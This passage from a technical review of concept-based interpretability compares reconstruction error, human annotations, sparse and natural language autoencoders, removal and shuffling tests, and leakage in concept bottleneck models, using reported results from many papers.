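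The ℓ1 penalty does distinguish the two networks, but it doesn't always favour the understandable one. The original concepts have a penalty of 1 for a bird with one of the properties and 2 for a bird with both. The rotated concepts have a penalty of 1.41 in either case. If every bird has at least one of the properties and 20% have both, the original concepts average 1.2, so the penalty favours them. If instead 60% have both, the original concepts average 1.6, and the penalty favours the rotated concepts.

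### Assumptions that determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them, apart from trivial changes such as their order. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that if two or more independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new value depends on every old one, yet the new values have the same joint distribution as the old. In the simplest case, two independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation about its centre. The original factors and the mixed ones can both generate the same data, so no method can tell from the data alone which set is the true one.

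The theorem applies when there are no labels and no further assumptions about the model or the data. Adding assumptions can make the concepts identifiable. A classical result on independent component analysis shows that if the factors are independent and mixed linearly, and at most one has a normal distribution, the data determine them up to order and scale. Sparsity can help too, but Korznikov and colleagues note that sparse dictionary learning, the problem that sparse autoencoders try to solve, remains non-identifiable under weak conditions.

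Class labels can supply some of the missing information. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proved that sufficiently diverse classes make hidden concepts identifiable without assuming a particular type of concept or formula for how concepts produce images. If some black birds have stout beaks and others don't, and the same is true of white birds, comparing the classes can separate colour from beak shape, which the single score in the crow example could not do.

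Identifiability guarantees only that training can recover the factors that generated the data. People may still have no name for those factors or fail to recognise them in a picture, so experiments have to test understanding directly.

### Training without the decoder

The most direct test is to remove the reconstruction loss and see whether the concepts get worse. Sarkar and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and published the images that most activated five concepts from each version. With the loss, the images for each concept had something in common. Without it, they found no common property and described the concepts as hard to understand.

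This supports having a decoder, but it is weak evidence that reconstruction error measures how understandable the concepts are. The comparison consists of pictures from one dataset, and no independent raters judged them. It also only compares having a decoder with not having one, so it doesn't show whether lowering the error from, say, 0.10 to 0.05 makes concepts easier to understand. With the decoder, each concept matched a single class, which makes it easy to get a row of similar images.

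Sarkar and colleagues also measured the distance between learned concept values and human-labelled attributes. Lower values are better.

| Method | Uses concept labels | Animals (AwA2) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | No | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | No | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 1.14 |

Without labels, their method's concepts were closer to the human attributes than SENN's were, by 0.02 on animals and 0.05 on birds. Adding labels brought them closer by a further 0.08 and 0.15. Both unlabelled methods train a decoder, so we can't tell from the small difference between them what reconstruction contributes. The distance is also hard to interpret because training doesn't assign unlabelled concepts to particular attributes. It therefore depends on which concept is compared with which attribute, and the definition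 doesn't give a step for pairing them.

### Comparing reconstruction with human annotations

The LCBM experiments provide better evidence because they measure both reconstruction and agreement with human annotations for several methods. For each dataset, an algorithm pairs the learned concepts with annotated ones so that they match as well as possible. The F1 score measures how well they match by combining the fraction of images activating a concept that have the annotated property with the fraction of images with the property that activate the concept. If a concept is active on 100 images, 100 images show striped wings, and 55 images are in both groups, the F1 score is 0.55.

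The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error, then the F1 score. BotCL appears here in the version with a decoder.

| Dataset | BotCL | SENN | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even digits | 1.40 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.88 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.57 / 0.41 | 0.93 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| Skin lesions | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.58 |
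| Birds | 0.07 / 0.34 | 0.05 / 0.41 | 0.05 / 0.55 |

The rankings agree on every dataset, except that SENN and LCBM have the same error on birds. Based on this table alone, reconstruction error would look like a good guide to which method's concepts match human ones.

However, the three methods also differ in other ways. LCBM has a prior on how often each concept is on, and its decoder receives 128 numbers per active concept instead of one. The extra numbers help with reconstruction, but the F1 score depends only on whether a concept is on or off. The bird result is an exception, because LCBM's concepts matched the annotations much better than SENN's even though the two methods' reconstructions were equally accurate.

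BotCL allows a more controlled comparison because it has one version with a decoder and one with a contrastive loss instead. The contrastive version had a higher F1 score on three datasets, the same score on one and a lower score on skin lesions, with differences of at most 0.04. On a second measure of alignment, which compares whole concept representations instead of on-off values, the contrastive version did better on all five datasets. The label-free method, which has no decoder but uses an image-text model, also matched the annotations better than SENN on CIFAR-100, skin lesions and birds. These results suggest that good reconstruction may not be necessary for interpretable concepts, although *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* describes it as necessary but not sufficient.

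Reconstruction errors also can't be compared across datasets. All three methods had their lowest reconstruction errors on birds, and also their lowest F1 scores. The difficulty of the pictures, the scale of the pixel values and the number of annotated properties all affect the results.

Some of LCBM's concepts are easy to understand but carry little information about the class. One CIFAR-10 concept covers animals and objects on dark backgrounds, and another covers animals on light ones. Such concepts are expected from a loss that rewards large areas of the right colour.

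### The study with 72 participants

The LCBM paper also tested its concepts on people. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about BotCL's. In one task, they looked for the one image out of five that did not come from the same concept as the others. In another, they saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth that belonged with them. In the third, they named a concept in one or two words, which is harder than approving a description written by the researchers, as participants did in FLINT's survey.

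Participants did better with LCBM's concepts on all three tasks. They were up to 25 percentage points more accurate at finding the intruder and up to 64 points more accurate at choosing the completing image. Different participants also gave more similar names to the same concept.

LCBM therefore did better than BotCL in the study, as it did on reconstruction error and F1 score. But the study included only these two methods, so it can't show whether reconstruction error predicts human understanding more generally. The questions used the images that activate each concept most strongly, so the concepts may be less clear on ordinary images. People can also find an intruder for the wrong reason. In one published example, the odd image was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so we can't tell from a correct answer which property the participant noticed.

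### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can use artificial data to check directly whether a method that reconstructs well has found the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated lists of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these lists, giving each the correct total number of units and number of active units. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the decoder does no better than always outputting the average and 1 if it makes no error.

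When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real networks, all four kinds reconstructed equally well, with an explained variance of 0.71, but the kind called TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, because a rare direction adds little to the average error.

When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none, and one recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK activates a fixed number of units for every input, which Korznikov and colleagues think allows fewer alternative solutions. An additional constraint can thus make the concepts recoverable, but the reconstruction score doesn't show whether it has.

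They also tested sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, where nobody knows the true directions. For comparison, they trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder's directions, and another fixed the encoder's. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

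| Version (JumpReLU autoencoder) | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 |

To score a unit's interpretability, one language model described the unit from up to 15 texts that activated it strongly. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the unit. In one comparison, these predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some units in the partly random versions responded to clear concepts, such as words for kindness and positive traits.

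This doesn't mean that random concepts are as good as learned ones. Soft-frozen directions can still learn a great deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's activations, which contain 2,304 numbers, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The versions with a random decoder also have a trained encoder, which can learn to activate a unit on a recognisable topic even if the unit's contribution to the reconstruction points in an arbitrary direction.

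The results show that good scores for reconstruction and interpretability are weak evidence that a method has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They suggest that new methods should at least clearly outperform the partly random versions.

### Testing units against human annotations

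In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They argue that good reconstruction alone can't show that units match human concepts, so they compared the units with the human-labelled bird attributes and the object labels in COCO.

They allowed up to three units to represent one attribute, because sparse autoencoders often split a concept across units. For example, a "striped belly" might activate one unit for stripes and another for the belly. They again based the matching score on F1. A larger set of units is more likely to match by accident, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

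A unit can still match an attribute by responding to another property that often occurs with it, so Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, and removed failed edits by hand. In one kind of edit, a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted while its pose and background stay the same. The pair scores 2 if the unit for "spotted" switches on and the unit for "solid" switches off, and 0 if neither unit responds.

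Both tests clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but three measures from earlier work did not reliably do this. One of them checks whether images that are close together in the original model stay close together in the autoencoder, and untrained autoencoders scored higher on it than trained ones. Like reconstruction error, this measure rewards preserving information, and random units can preserve a lot of information without corresponding to human concepts.

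Larger autoencoders often did worse on the edited images. For TopK autoencoders on bird images, the matching score rose up to 2,048 units, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. More units should make reconstruction easier, because the 32 active units can come from a larger pool. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though the best size depended on the type of autoencoder and the images.

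Their comparison with supervised classifiers is the most directly relevant to the second premise. For each attribute, they trained a simple linear classifier on the image model's original numbers. These classifiers recognised the attributes much better than the matched units did. The original numbers therefore contained information about the attributes, but the autoencoders had turned only part of it into units that people could match with an attribute.

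All of these scores depend on the annotations. A unit could score poorly because it responds to something that people easily recognise but nobody labelled, and errors in the bird attribute labels would lower even a perfect unit's score.

### When better reconstruction mixes concepts

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that reconstruction can also favour mixed concepts. Suppose every photograph shows webbed feet, water or both, and 40% show both. Leaving out a property that is present adds 1 to the squared error.

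| Units available | Limit per photograph | Average number active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feet" and "water" | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "Feet" and "water" | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| "Feet", "water" and "feet with water" | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

With pure units, the average error and the average number of active units add up to 1.4 in both rows, the average number of properties per photograph. The mixed unit avoids this trade-off by representing two properties at once, so an autoencoder trained for low error and few active units will tend to learn it. Naming that unit "webbed feet" would be partly wrong.

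Mencattini and colleagues measure mixing as 1 − cos² of the angle between a unit's direction and the closest true concept. A pure unit scores 0, and an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles scores 0.5. They prove that stricter limits on mixing can never improve the best possible combination of error and sparsity, and can make it worse. How much worse depends mainly on how often concepts occur together. The exact amounts rely on simplifying assumptions, such as that all true concepts lie at right angles to each other.

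They also observed the effect while training a tiny autoencoder, with three units and two active at a time, on data made of four concepts. Its units began close to single concepts, then rotated into mixtures as the error fell below what units that each matched one concept could achieve. In the crow example, a rotation left the reconstruction error unchanged, but here it lowered the error.

Automatic interpretability scores may also be unreliable. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how any valid measure of mixing should change with error and sparsity, then tested whether common measures behave that way on autoencoders for language models. None clearly passed, and the method that uses a language model to describe units did worse than much simpler ones. Korznikov and colleagues used a method of this type to get their 90% and 88% figures.

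A later paper, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), proposes a method that reconstructs less accurately but learns better concepts. It studies autoencoders that process an image model's activations patch by patch. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the usual loss, so the loss doesn't encourage an autoencoder to use the same unit for neighbouring patches of grass. The resulting concepts often have holes, or different units cover parts of the same object. The proposed method, Spatial-SAE, adds a penalty that encourages neighbouring patches to share some of their concepts, while other units record local details.

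On DINOv2, the match between TopK units and human-labelled image regions rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 would equal a supervised linear classifier. Reconstruction became worse, especially for fine detail. Each type of autoencoder was also tested in 300 settings on artificial data with known concepts. With TopK, the new method recovered concepts better but reconstructed worse in every setting. With JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each unit, it reconstructed better in every setting and recovered concepts better in nearly all. Low error and recognisable concepts can therefore go together, but improving one doesn't reliably improve the other.

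### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders seem to avoid the problem by using English text in place of concept values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them for language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden activation into a written description, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved during training.

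Training maximises the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. This number can look high by chance, because many activations in a network resemble each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity to mismatched activations, called the floor:

corrected score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

A similarity of 0.9 with a floor of 0.8 gives a corrected score of only 0.5. But even a perfect corrected score wouldn't show that the description is true.

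The objection from the rotation example also applies to descriptions in words. A verbalizer could write "a text about dogs" whenever the activation comes from a baking recipe, and "a baking recipe" whenever it comes from a text about dogs. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, the reconstruction error stays the same. The descriptions are readable English, but they mislead anyone who takes the words in their usual sense.

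Other parts of the training have to discourage such private codes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the language model Claude summarised the text preceding each activation, and both models first learn from these pairs of activations and summaries. This step was meant to stabilise training, but it also connects the descriptions to ordinary English before reconstruction training begins.

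*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares systems that began reconstruction training with plausible descriptions and systems that began with implausible ones, such as descriptions of dogs for a baking recipe. The paper avoids calling the descriptions true or false, because nobody can fully check what an activation represents. Reconstruction training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the implausible group, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the plausible group.

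Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that reconstruction training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details and writing defects. Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to output a single activation. Suppose one description fits the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) equally well, and another fits (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). The best single guess for both descriptions is (3, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.95 to each of the four activations, so the descriptions get the same score even though they fit different activations.

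Chen therefore trained the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that fit a description. On three families of language models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

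## Checking whether the network's answer depends on its concepts

A concept can be easy to understand even if the network never used it to reach its answer. Researchers check whether the network used a concept by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. This test works only if the change affects something the network uses, and in several published tests it doesn't.

### Three separate claims

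Suppose an explanation lists wheels as the main reason why a network classified a photograph as a car. A user could take this to mean any of three things:

1. The outputs agree. A classifier that receives only the concept values also answers "car".
2. The answer depends on the concept. If the concept changes, the network's answer changes too.
3. The concept plays the role its name suggests. Its value is high because the photograph shows wheels, and the network uses it as evidence of wheels.

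*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter and requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. Evidence that the answer depends on a concept shows more than matching outputs does, but it does not meet the stricter standard because it does not show how the network uses the concept.

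### Wheels and roads

A network could learn to tell cars from boats using training photographs in which all the cars are on roads and all the boats are on water. Its hidden representation might contain one number for wheels and one for road, with the final layer using only the road number. If a side branch copies only the wheel number as the concept "wheels" and passes it to a small concept classifier, the fidelity loss can't correct the mismatch, because both numbers lead to the same answer on every training photograph.

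| Photograph | Wheels | Road | Network's answer | Concept classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 1 | car | car |
| Boat on water | 0 | 0 | boat | boat |
| Car on a ferry | 1 | 0 | boat | car |
| Boat on a street | 0 | 1 | car | boat |

On ordinary photographs, the explanation and the network always give the same answer. If a test set of 1,000 photographs includes ten cars on ferries and ten boats on streets, they still agree on 98% of it. But the explanation is wrong for all 1,000, because the network never uses wheels.

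In a photograph of a car on a road, setting the "wheels" value to zero changes the concept classifier's answer to "boat". The network's answer is still "car", because the network doesn't take that value as input. Removing the wheels from the photograph itself also changes the classifier's answer to "boat" and leaves the network's as "car". Only removing the road changes the network's answer.

The third claim can fail even if the second is true. Suppose the network is a bottleneck and computes its answer from the value called "wheels", but the encoder responds to roads. Setting the value to zero changes the answer, so the answer depends on that value. Removing the wheels from the photograph changes neither the value nor the answer, which shows that the name is wrong.

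Editing one concept in a photograph may also require changing others. For example, a face made to look older would normally also have greyer hair. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, address this by combining the classifier with a causal model of how the concepts influence each other and a generator that turns concepts into images. They calculate the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding an absent concept would produce an answer the classifier did not originally give. Suppose 100 pictures have no wheels and the network does not classify any of them as a car. If adding wheels made it answer "car" for 30 of them, the probability would be 0.30.

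In the example, the probability is 0 for wheels and 1 for roads if each can change without the other. But if the causal model assumes that wheels lead to roads, adding wheels also adds a road, so wheels get a probability of 1 even though the network ignores them. Bjøru and colleagues therefore stress that users must interpret an explanation under the same assumptions that produced it.

### Setting active concepts to zero

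Sarkar and colleagues tested their concepts with an intervention: they scaled the concept values to between 0 and 1, set every value above a threshold to zero, and predicted the class from the rest. They took lower accuracy after this change as a sign of a more faithful explanation. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for versions trained without concept labels and, where labels exist, for a concept bottleneck model.

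| Dataset | SENN | Sarkar and colleagues | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50% → 66.57% | 90.86% → 43.19% | no labels |
| ImageNet | 58.55% → 43.91% | 59.73% → 34.52% | no labels |
| Animals (AwA2) | 76.41% → 61.39% | 79.29% → 37.61% | 81.61% → 40.29% |
| Birds | 58.81% → 47.22% | 61.49% → 34.38% | 64.17% → 36.11% |

The large drop for Sarkar and colleagues' system shows that its second classifier uses the concept values, which was certain beforehand because this classifier has no other input. The main network's prediction doesn't pass through the concepts, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have stayed at 91.68% however the concepts were changed. The test therefore provides no evidence about the main network, which is the one the concepts are supposed to explain.

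The same test does apply to the real predictions of SENN and the concept bottleneck. SENN's smaller drop fits the evidence that its weights can account for much of the prediction. But the comparison also depends on how many values exceed the threshold, which can differ between methods.

With the active concepts removed, the second classifier still identified 34.38% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 species. The weaker values therefore carry a lot of information about the species, which an explanation listing only the most active concepts would leave out.

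Sarkar and colleagues also show examples in which setting the top concept to zero changes the prediction, sometimes from a wrong class to the right one. They selected these as successful examples, so the examples don't show how often one concept determines the prediction.

### SENN's removal test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test whether the concepts that SENN marks as important really are important. They remove one concept at a time by setting its weights to zero, record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and calculate the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. They argue that removal is more meaningful in SENN than in an ordinary network, where pixels have to be replaced with black or average values. They compare SENN with two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, on tabular data, and also test SENN's learned concepts on handwritten digits.

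The earlier crow example shows how the test works. With all three concepts, "crow" has a probability of 88%.

| Concept removed | Weight for "crow" | Probability of "crow" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| black plumage | 2.0 | 74% |
| stout beak | 1.5 | 55% |
| webbed feet | −3.0 | 93% |

The correlation between the weights and the drops is 0.82. It is below 1 partly because removing the beak also removes evidence against "cormorant", which the weights for "crow" don't show.

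A useless explanation can score higher on this test. In the degenerate SENN described earlier, every concept value is 1 and only the first concept has nonzero weights. Removing the first concept lowers the probability of "crow" to 50%, and removing either of the others doesn't change it. The correlation is exactly 1, although the concepts contain no information about the photograph. The test changes the weights, so it can't detect a network that ignores differences in the concept values.

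### Shuffling the concept values

Parekh and colleagues instead shuffled the concept values for each image, so that one concept's value might go to another, and measured accuracy again. All four datasets have ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Dataset | SENN | FLINT's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.4% → 97.9% | 98.3% → 10.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.2% → 73.3% | 86.8% → 10.2% |
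| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% → 60.3% | 84.0% → 9.6% |
| QuickDraw | 85.5% → 85.2% | 85.4% → 10.5% |

Shuffling the concept values reduced FLINT's interpreter to chance on every dataset but barely affected SENN on digits and sketches. This is strong evidence that SENN's answers can depend very little on which concept has which value. Shuffling would also detect the degenerate SENN, because rearranging three identical values has no effect.

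The test is crude because it changes all the concepts at once and produces combinations that may never occur with real images. It can show that the answer depends on which concept has which value, but not whether a particular explanation identifies the right concept.

It also tests only FLINT's interpreter, not its predictor, and Parekh and colleagues can't guarantee that explanations of the predictor are completely faithful. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to define faithfulness when the predictor and the interpreter are different models. They suggest letting the interpreter make the decisions, which would also give users a smaller model.

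This solves the problem by replacing the predictor, the model that needs explaining, with the interpreter. The two disagree on one bird photograph in five, so an organisation that switched to the interpreter would need to test accuracy again. Knowing that the interpreter's answers depend on its concepts also wouldn't explain the predictor's past decisions.

### VisCoIN's test on regenerated images

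For VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues combined removal with the image generator. They regenerate an image from its concept values, then set every concept with a relevance above a threshold to zero and regenerate it again. Their score is the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class:

drop = g(x̃)_c − g(x_rem)_c

Here g is the prediction from the concepts, x̃ is the ordinary reconstruction, x_rem is the reconstruction without the relevant concepts, and c is the class that VisCoIN predicted for the original image. As a control, Parekh and colleagues removed the same number of concepts at random. The table gives the median drop over 1,000 test images, with a relevance threshold of 0.1.

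| Images | Random concepts | FLINT | Sarkar and colleagues | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.267 |
| Birds | 0.034 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.251 |
| Cars | 0.035 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.161 |

On birds, removing VisCoIN's relevant concepts lowered the probability about seven times as much as removing random ones. On faces, FLINT did best at a threshold of 0.2, and the method of Sarkar and colleagues did best at 0.4.

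The test depends on the decoder as well as the concepts, so FLINT's low score on birds doesn't show that its answers don't depend on its concepts. FLINT correctly classified only 4.5% of its own reconstructed birds, so for most images the predicted species probably had a low probability even before the removal. VisCoIN again benefits from its reconstruction-classification loss, and giving this loss more weight raised its faithfulness score.

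The score is based on VisCoIN's own prediction, which is computed from the concepts by design. Running the frozen classifier on the same pairs of pictures would test whether its answer changes too. Even then, if removing "webbed feet" also removes the water, either change could have lowered the probability of "cormorant".

### Controls for removal tests

The random control in VisCoIN's test is useful but lenient. A random selection from 256 concepts will include many that are inactive or irrelevant to the image, and setting an inactive concept to zero changes nothing. A stricter control would remove the same number of concepts, with about the same total activation but low relevance. If this lowers the probability just as much, the network may be reacting to the size of the change.

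The replacement value matters too. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A value of zero may not mean that the concept is absent, and changing one concept's value may affect other concepts. The altered representation may also be unlike any the network saw in training, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real images. They cite earlier work in which researchers hid a model's use of undesirable features on real inputs by altering its behaviour on such unrealistic ones.

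Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests altogether because of these objections. A less drastic response is to replace a concept value with one from another real image and check whether the conclusion stays the same. This keeps each value within its normal range, although the combination of values can still be unusual.

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose a network recognises a crow if the photograph shows either black plumage or a stout beak. When a photograph shows both, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both concepts seem unimportant. Removing both does change the answer, so testers need to change groups of concepts as well as single ones.

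### How information leaks through a bottleneck

In a strict bottleneck, the answer can depend only on the concept values, which settles the second claim for the values taken together. The third claim remains open, because a value can contain information that its name doesn't describe.

For example, crows and ravens both have black wings, so the concept "black wings" should not separate them. But suppose the encoder gives the concept a value of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, and the final classifier calculates the score for "crow" as 100 × (value − 0.90).

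| | Crow | Raven |
|---|---|---|
| Value for "black wings" | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Value after rounding | 1 | 1 |
| Score for "crow" | 5 | −5 |
| Probability of "crow" | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The decimals encode the species, but an explanation would attribute both answers to black wings. With three decimals, the values from 0.800 to 0.999 could encode all 200 bird species in this one concept, and every value would still round to 1.

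Joint training can reward this. In the example, if crows and ravens are equally common, the average concept loss is 0.107, only slightly higher than the 0.105 for an encoder that gives both species a value of 0.90. But the species loss falls from 0.693, the loss for guessing between two classes, to 0.007, which means classification is nearly perfect.

Leakage also undermines concept interventions. Suppose a user sees a raven, confirms that its wings are black and raises that concept's value from 0.85 to 1. The score for "crow" rises to 10, so the network responds to a correct change by giving almost all its probability to the wrong species.

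Sinha and Zhang credit Mahinpei and colleagues with discovering leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that learning the concepts and the task together caused substantial leakage, even when the training removed correlations between concepts. Sinha and Zhang also say this work found that yes-or-no values leak more than soft ones. This can't be right for a given encoder, because rounding its soft values to yes or no can only remove information. In the example, rounding removes the difference between crows and ravens.

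Other early studies tested whether concept values respond to the right part of an image. According to Sinha and Zhang, Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that maps of the pixels influencing a concept also included irrelevant background. Raman and colleagues later hid the part of the image containing a concept, and bottleneck models still produced values for some of the hidden concepts. For example, a model may have predicted the value for a hidden beak from the rest of the bird. That might improve accuracy, but the value would no longer reflect what the photograph shows.

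### Measures and remedies for leakage

A simple check is to round the concept values, retrain the final classifier and compare its accuracy with the original's. In the crow and raven example, accuracy would fall to 50%. A drop doesn't prove leakage, because a soft value may legitimately record how much of a wing is black. Leakage is also possible without a drop, since many yes-or-no values can together encode the class. Where researchers know the correct rule for combining concepts, they can use it in place of the trained classifier, as in the Elements experiment.

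Concepts learned without labels have no stated meaning until someone names them, so leakage can be measured only after that. The same value in the same network might look free of leakage if the concept is named "dark bird" but not if it is named "black wings".

Sinha and Zhang describe remedies that reflect different views of why bottlenecks leak. In 2022, Sawada and Nakamura proposed that a bottleneck leaks because it is too small to hold the information the task needs, so they added concepts learned without labels. The same year, Havasi and colleagues attributed leakage to entangled concepts and added a side channel, which lets the final prediction use the image as well as the concepts. GlanceNets, also from 2022, separates the image into independent factors, matches some of them to the concepts, and rejects images unlike those in its training data.

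A side channel can keep information that doesn't belong in the named concepts out of them, but it also makes the explanation less complete. If the network recognises a car from the road through the side channel, the value for "wheels" may be accurate and still have no effect on the answer. Users would need to know how much of each prediction comes from the side channel.

Another remedy is to limit how many concepts can contribute to an answer. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that a large concept layer can support accurate predictions even with random weights, as the experiments with random combinations also showed. They build on the "number of effective concepts", a measure introduced by Srivastava and colleagues in 2024. Capping this number makes it harder for a random set of concepts to recreate the whole hidden representation.

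Their system also drops the trained final classifier. One concept layer computes values from the image, and another computes them from each possible class name. The system multiplies the matching values, ignores negative ones, and adds the few largest products. When limited to five effective concepts, the system averaged 71.08% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.48 points above the strongest competitor.

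These limits reduce leakage but can't rule it out, because a single concept was enough to encode the species in the example above. Shi and colleagues also train both concept layers partly on classification accuracy, so the layers could learn the same unintended meaning. A second loss, based on concept labels from an object detector and a text model, discourages this.

### The 2025 test of concept-based explanations

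Kumar and Ahuja tested seven post-hoc methods that find concepts without labels. They call an explanation "faithful" if a simple calculation based on it reproduces the network's outputs. This is a strict form of output fidelity, and it addresses the first of the three claims.

They argue that earlier measures made explanations look better than they were. Some methods show users a list of concepts and their importance, but calculate the reported agreement by rebuilding the hidden representation and running the network's final layer on it. Users can't do this in their heads, and the calculation ignores the importance scores they see. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only what the explanation contains:

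estimated score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (value of concept k)

They compare these estimates with the network's real scores for all classes. They also convert both into probabilities, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. This probability error ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the estimated probability would have to move to other classes to match the network's.

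To check the measure, they used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of objects. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomised the importance scores, and then the concepts as well. A good measure should give no error for the perfect explanation and a large error once the explanation is random. The table shows the probability error under three measures, including the one ICE uses and the completeness approach of Yeh and colleagues.

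| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues | ICE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0 | 0 |
| Random importance | 0.865 | 0 | 0.862 |
| Random importance and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

Only SURF detected the random importance scores. Yeh and colleagues' approach gave much better scores to fully random concepts than to perfect ones, because its trained decoder can extract information from random concepts and evidently failed to learn the right conversion for the perfect ones.

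SURF has an advantage in this check because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that its calculation uses. Still, the check shows how misleading agreement on the top class can be. With random importance scores, the estimate gave the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the images, even though its probability error was 0.862.

The main comparison used five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions in the hidden representation instead of one. CDISCO finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. Rank correlation is 1 if the explanation ranks all the classes in the same order as the network does.

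| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Results on other tasks were also mixed. For a network that predicts facial attributes, the match with its answers ranged from 19.6% for CRAFT to 96.6% for MCD. For a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

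They give two reasons for the errors. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts for "crow" work poorly on a photograph of a car. Most methods also don't require the concepts to account for the network's scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the scores only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation and that users never see.

Using more concepts often didn't help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. HU-MCD was better than MCD only when both used few concepts. A removal test in the original HU-MCD paper had favoured HU-MCD, so the choice of test can change which method looks best.

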